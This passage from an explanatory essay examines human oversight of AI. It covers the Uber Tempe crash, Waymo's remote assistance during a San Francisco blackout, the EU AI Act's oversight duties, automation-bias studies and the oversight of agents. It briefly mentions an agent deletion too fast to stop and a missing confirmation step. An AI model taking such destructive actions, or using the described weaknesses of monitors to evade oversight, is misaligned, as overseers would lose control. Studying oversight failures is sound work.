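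It is also unclear whether ordinary people blame the nearest human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI system made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

| Version of the story | User | AI |
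|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. They depended on whether the AI had chosen the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles: the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants then rated the human as the greater cause, even for the same action. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but they did not lower their rating of the AI.

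These results count against a general tendency to make the human user a crumple zone, and Carro and Lagnado cite two earlier studies in which people blamed the humans in autonomous vehicles less than the vehicles' systems. But the user in the story only gave an instruction, whereas the prosecutor in Arizona told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. A company that hires someone to supervise a machine gives that person a duty they can fail to meet. The finding about developers is perhaps more relevant to her case, because it suggests people judge a user less harshly when they hear what the company did.

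### Was the car under meaningful human control?

Having a person in the driver's seat did not put this car under effective control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what would in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
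- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. A driverless train that stops for anyone on the track could meet both, while a car with an alert driver could fail to meet them if the driver did not understand how the car behaved.

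Uber's car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to stop, and surely everyone at Uber would have agreed. The car could respond to that reason at a crosswalk, but in the middle of the block it did so only if the software consistently recognised a pedestrian. In the last second, it responded instead to its designers' reasons for avoiding false alarms.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. Vasquez had trained on the system and its limitations, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. But knowing that a car can make mistakes is different from knowing that it will delay braking for a second without alerting the operator. The engineers understood the delay, but they relied on an operator whose attention hardly anyone checked. Uber had no safety manager responsible for putting these facts together. The car probably failed the condition if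 it requires one person to have understood the whole arrangement. If understanding the braking rules was enough, the car met it, and responsibility traces to the people who approved those rules as well as to Vasquez.

The most serious objection to this account is that it does not settle whose reasons count. Passengers want a comfortable ride, the company wants to test more cars, and pedestrians want to cross the road safely. This hardly matters in the Tempe case, because no plausible ranking puts comfort above Herzberg's life. But engineers also have to decide how many needless emergency stops to accept for each crash they prevent, and they cannot work out that number from the principle "respond to the relevant reasons".

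### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Driverless taxis have no operator on board who could lose concentration. A car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, can send a question to a person in an office when its software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these remote staff answer questions but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that the car can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

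This avoids the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, because people are better at answering a question than at watching an empty road. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and someone has to be free to give it.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and that the backlog delayed some responses, which added to congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped fairly well at first, and that the checks built up as the blackout continued into the evening.

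A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 70 people each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If a blackout raises the number of questions to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After 20 minutes, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait more than eight minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

Waymo's first account understated the disruption. More than 1,500 of its cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times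 and once waited 53 minutes. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The backlog may not explain every stalled car, because the whole city was gridlocked. Waymo could settle this, but at a hearing in March it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for its fleet.

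Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith put more emphasis on the cars' design. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place while it waits for an answer from one that pauses where it is. The two views are compatible, because more staff would have shortened the queue and a better place to wait would have made it less harmful.

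Uber's car kept going when its human operator did nothing, while Waymo's cars stopped. Stopping is usually the safer default for a single car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block a city's ambulances.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to an outage, so cars don't have to send a request about each dark traffic light (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it doesn't help at intersections where police direct traffic by hand, as they did on the evening of the December outage. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars for a software update because they had trouble with such intersections and with closed freeway lanes (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

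A remote worker can answer promptly and still be wrong. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the worker, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car's system could have rejected the answer, but it had sent the question because its own assessment was uncertain, so it was unlikely to detect the error.

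Waymo's cars have passed school buses many other times. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began examining whether a software fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell how much driverless cars depend on help from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that the senator asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. No federal standard governs how quickly those staff must respond or how many cars each may serve.

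## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 makes human oversight one of them. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or the administration of justice, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

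This classification doesn't depend on whether a system is an agent. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even though, like the hospital program that predicted costs, it has little agency. A language-model agent that tidies an inbox generally isn't high-risk, however autonomously it acts.

### What the provider must make possible

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hiring tool, these might be a software company and a supermarket chain.

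The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product, for instance by hiding an applicant's score until the recruiter has written her own assessment. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter recheck every twentieth rejection.

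The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
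- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Users in the hospitals lacked the third ability and mistook a prediction of cost for a measure of illness. The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because someone can be aware of a bias and still have it.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both people are in the loop, while the rest of Article 14 describes someone on the loop.

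The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer helps less when both make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, one reviewer would let through 200, and two whose mistakes were unrelated would let through 40. But if both trust the same confidence score on the screen, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the number could stay close to 200.

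The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection. Police still must not make a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because a system identified that person in recorded footage.

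### What the deployer must do

That limit on the police comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must tell people if a system makes or assists decisions about them.

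Companies often assume that an organisational chart satisfies the duty to assign oversight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart can show who has the job, and Uber's would have shown a trained operator with full authority to brake. But it can't show whether an overseer has time to do the job or whether her manager will support her when she rejects the machine's ranking.

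### The contrast with data protection law

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as explicit consent.

Baum and Laux argue that this wording naturally requires a human in the loop, and that someone who approves everything without thinking could satisfy it. Article 14 instead requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A recruiter who monitors the tool's behavior and can stop it, without approving each rejection, may therefore protect applicants better than one who approves every rejection without reading it.

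Courts and regulators have narrowed the gap between Article 14 and the GDPR's Article 22. European data protection authorities say that Article 22 still applies to a decision when human involvement is only token. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a company can't always avoid Article 22 by having a bank clerk act on the score.

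Even so, Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that people lose its protection once a human has a part in the decision, and may learn little about what that human did. The Commission has tried to prevent a similar evasion of the AI Act. Its draft guidelines make clear that adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class (Bauer, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

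### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, classified by their use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
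| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delays are 16 and 12 months and did not roll back any rules that already applied. Parliament and the Council justified the delays by pointing to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that assess compliance.

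Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design never changes.

The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent still applies.

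### Do experts notice when the machine is wrong?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a competent person who can override a system will do so when it makes a mistake. Radiologists are a good test of this assumption because they are highly trained and can see the same image that the system analyses.

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

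Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment used no real AI product, so it measured how readers respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a medical product, and rarer errors might be harder to catch because readers would have less reason to suspect them.

In another study, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose a torn knee ligament from MRI scans, with and without AI assistance. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance. Because this is a share of errors, not of scans, the clinicians may still have made fewer errors overall with assistance. If so, a hospital might reasonably choose to use the AI, but it could not rely on its clinicians to catch the remaining errors, since nearly half of those came from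 trusting the AI.

### Do recruiters correct a biased machine?

A person reading a medical image can look for a right answer. Discrimination is harder to see, because each rejection may look reasonable by itself.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other European Commission researchers, describes an experiment on whether oversight prevents discrimination. In the experiment, 528 people in Italy and Germany first added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

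Next, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking were each shown 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair, as if deciding whom to employ or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned each professional to have no AI, the fair program or the generic one. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well. Those with the generic program knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

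The warning made no detectable difference, since professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. They had somewhat favoured women and Germans without AI, but they discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic program, which favoured men and Germans. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals often overrode the program. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The overrides did not cancel the program's discrimination, because the professionals made them partly to suit their own preferences.

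The hiring program departed from what people needed because its objective was to predict performance and left out equal treatment. The developers could correct this by removing two inputs, although doing so lowered the program's measured accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%. The overseers had a financial reason not to correct it, because they earned money for performance but not for fairness. In later interviews, 13 of them said that in their real jobs they also put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An overseer can have the competence and authority that Article 26 requires and still serve the employer's interests rather than the applicant's.

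People followed the machine much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 528 people online to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two White candidates and two who were Black, Asian or Hispanic were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and could set their bias. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, from an analysis of 1,526 tasks across all jobs.

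| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Entirely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

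Participants resisted a little when the bias was total, but they reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were sometimes strongly influenced by them.

People probably followed the machine to different degrees in the two experiments because the candidates and the incentives differed. The American candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie with no apparent downside, and their pay didn't depend on their choice. The European professionals saw clear differences between applicants and had money at stake. In both experiments, though, people who had chosen without a bias against a group began to disadvantage that group when the machine did.

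### When a person makes the result worse

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

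The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person can improve on a more accurate machine only if she can tell which cases to take over. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. If she replaces its answer with her own in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, accuracy falls to 86% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70).

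This is a problem for Article 14, because better systems may benefit less from human oversight. But the meta-analysis compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, so a combination that does worse than the AI may still do better than an unaided person. It also measures average performance, whereas Article 14 aims to prevent harm. A hospital may accept slightly lower accuracy to have someone who can stop a rare disaster, but the mammogram experiment suggests it should first test whether that person would notice one.

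Such tests are uncommon partly because outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is able to oversee a system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can check whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but that appointment and training are poor signs of whether she can catch an error. Planting known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code, would give better evidence.

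### Does a duty of oversight make bad systems respectable?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He added that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in *Humanwashing*).

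Suppose a welfare agency buys a program that wrongly flags many families for fraud. When critics object, the agency answers that a caseworker reviews every flag. She has five minutes for each family, cannot see how the program reached its conclusion, and nearly always agrees with it. If a family loses its benefits by mistake, the supplier can say that it only made a recommendation, and the agency can blame the caseworker. Without the promise of human review, the agency might not have been able to buy the program. Elish's moral crumple zone explains who gets blamed afterwards, while Green's argument also addresses why the agency adopts the system.

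Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed. But public review is slow and requires expertise, and a good system may be delayed while people suffer from the bad decisions it would have replaced. Approval can also make a flawed system seem respectable, just as a human reviewer can. Green wrote about governments, so his proposal doesn't directly cover a private employer's hiring tool.

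The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and to check that the system is in an EU database. The assessment must cover how people will oversee the system. But the public does not vote on whether the systems are used. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider checks its own compliance. Within this group, according to the 2026 amendments, outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems.

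Baum and Laux defend oversight by arguing for better-designed roles. They would divide the work into three layers, with one person monitoring individual decisions, another reviewing patterns across decisions, and a third checking that the organisation follows its rules. They also suggest showing overseers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark, which could break the habit of agreeing with the machine.

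In the American hiring experiment, each participant saw only four shortlists, too few to reveal a moderate bias. An analyst with all 1,526 could have found it quickly. The same was true of the hospital scores. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, also recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that continuously monitors outcomes.

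There is less evidence that better preparation helps the person who makes each decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening applicants. Taking the test first seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because reviewing patterns across decisions is also a form of institutional oversight, although it happens after adoption rather than before. The experiments support Green's doubts about a lone reviewer, but neither they nor Baum and Laux have yet shown whether layered oversight would work. A company could test this by planting biased recommendations and counting how many each layer catches.

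### Agents that act without pausing

Most of Article 14's requirements are easiest to apply to a system that produces one output at a time and waits for someone to use it. An agent may take thousands of actions before anyone sees a result. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 5,760 actions in an eight-hour day, and a person who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would need 16 hours.

A person who reviews only the final result misses much of what the agent decided. Suppose an employer asks an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent reads 600 profiles, writes to 60 people and books interviews with 12. A manager can override any of those 12 choices, but she never sees the other 588 people, and her list would not show any discrimination against them.

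The powers to reverse an output and to stop the system also have limits. The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for anyone to stop. Whether a stopped system is in a "safe state" depends on its surroundings, as Waymo's stalled cars showed. Stopping a hiring agent is harmless by comparison, unless the agent has rejected half the applicants and not yet contacted the rest.

Baum and Laux suggest that oversight of agents may have to be mostly anticipatory, with people setting and revising limits rather than watching each action. Article 14 leaves room for this, because providers can build oversight measures into the system, and those measures must match its autonomy. But limits alone would probably not be enough, because the abilities Article 14 lists for overseers still include monitoring and intervention, and Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone in a position to do both. A deployer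 could combine the two approaches by restricting the agent's permissions, requiring approval for a few consequential steps, and having someone examine the full record, including the people the agent rejected.

The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that specifies which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to examine, but the list adds nothing about how people should oversee an agent.

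In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can reach. They should then define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the next step, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. The framework also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much because it has worked well before.

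Singapore's framework fits agents better than a general duty to oversee a system, because it directs people's attention to the steps that matter most. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single requests, which supports this focus. The framework is voluntary, whereas a European deployer will have to comply with Article 26 once it applies. But the framework can cover an inbox assistant or a coding agent that the European rules on high-risk systems would usually leave out.

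A checkpoint also works only if something other than the agent enforces it, such as the confirmation step that was missing at Railway.
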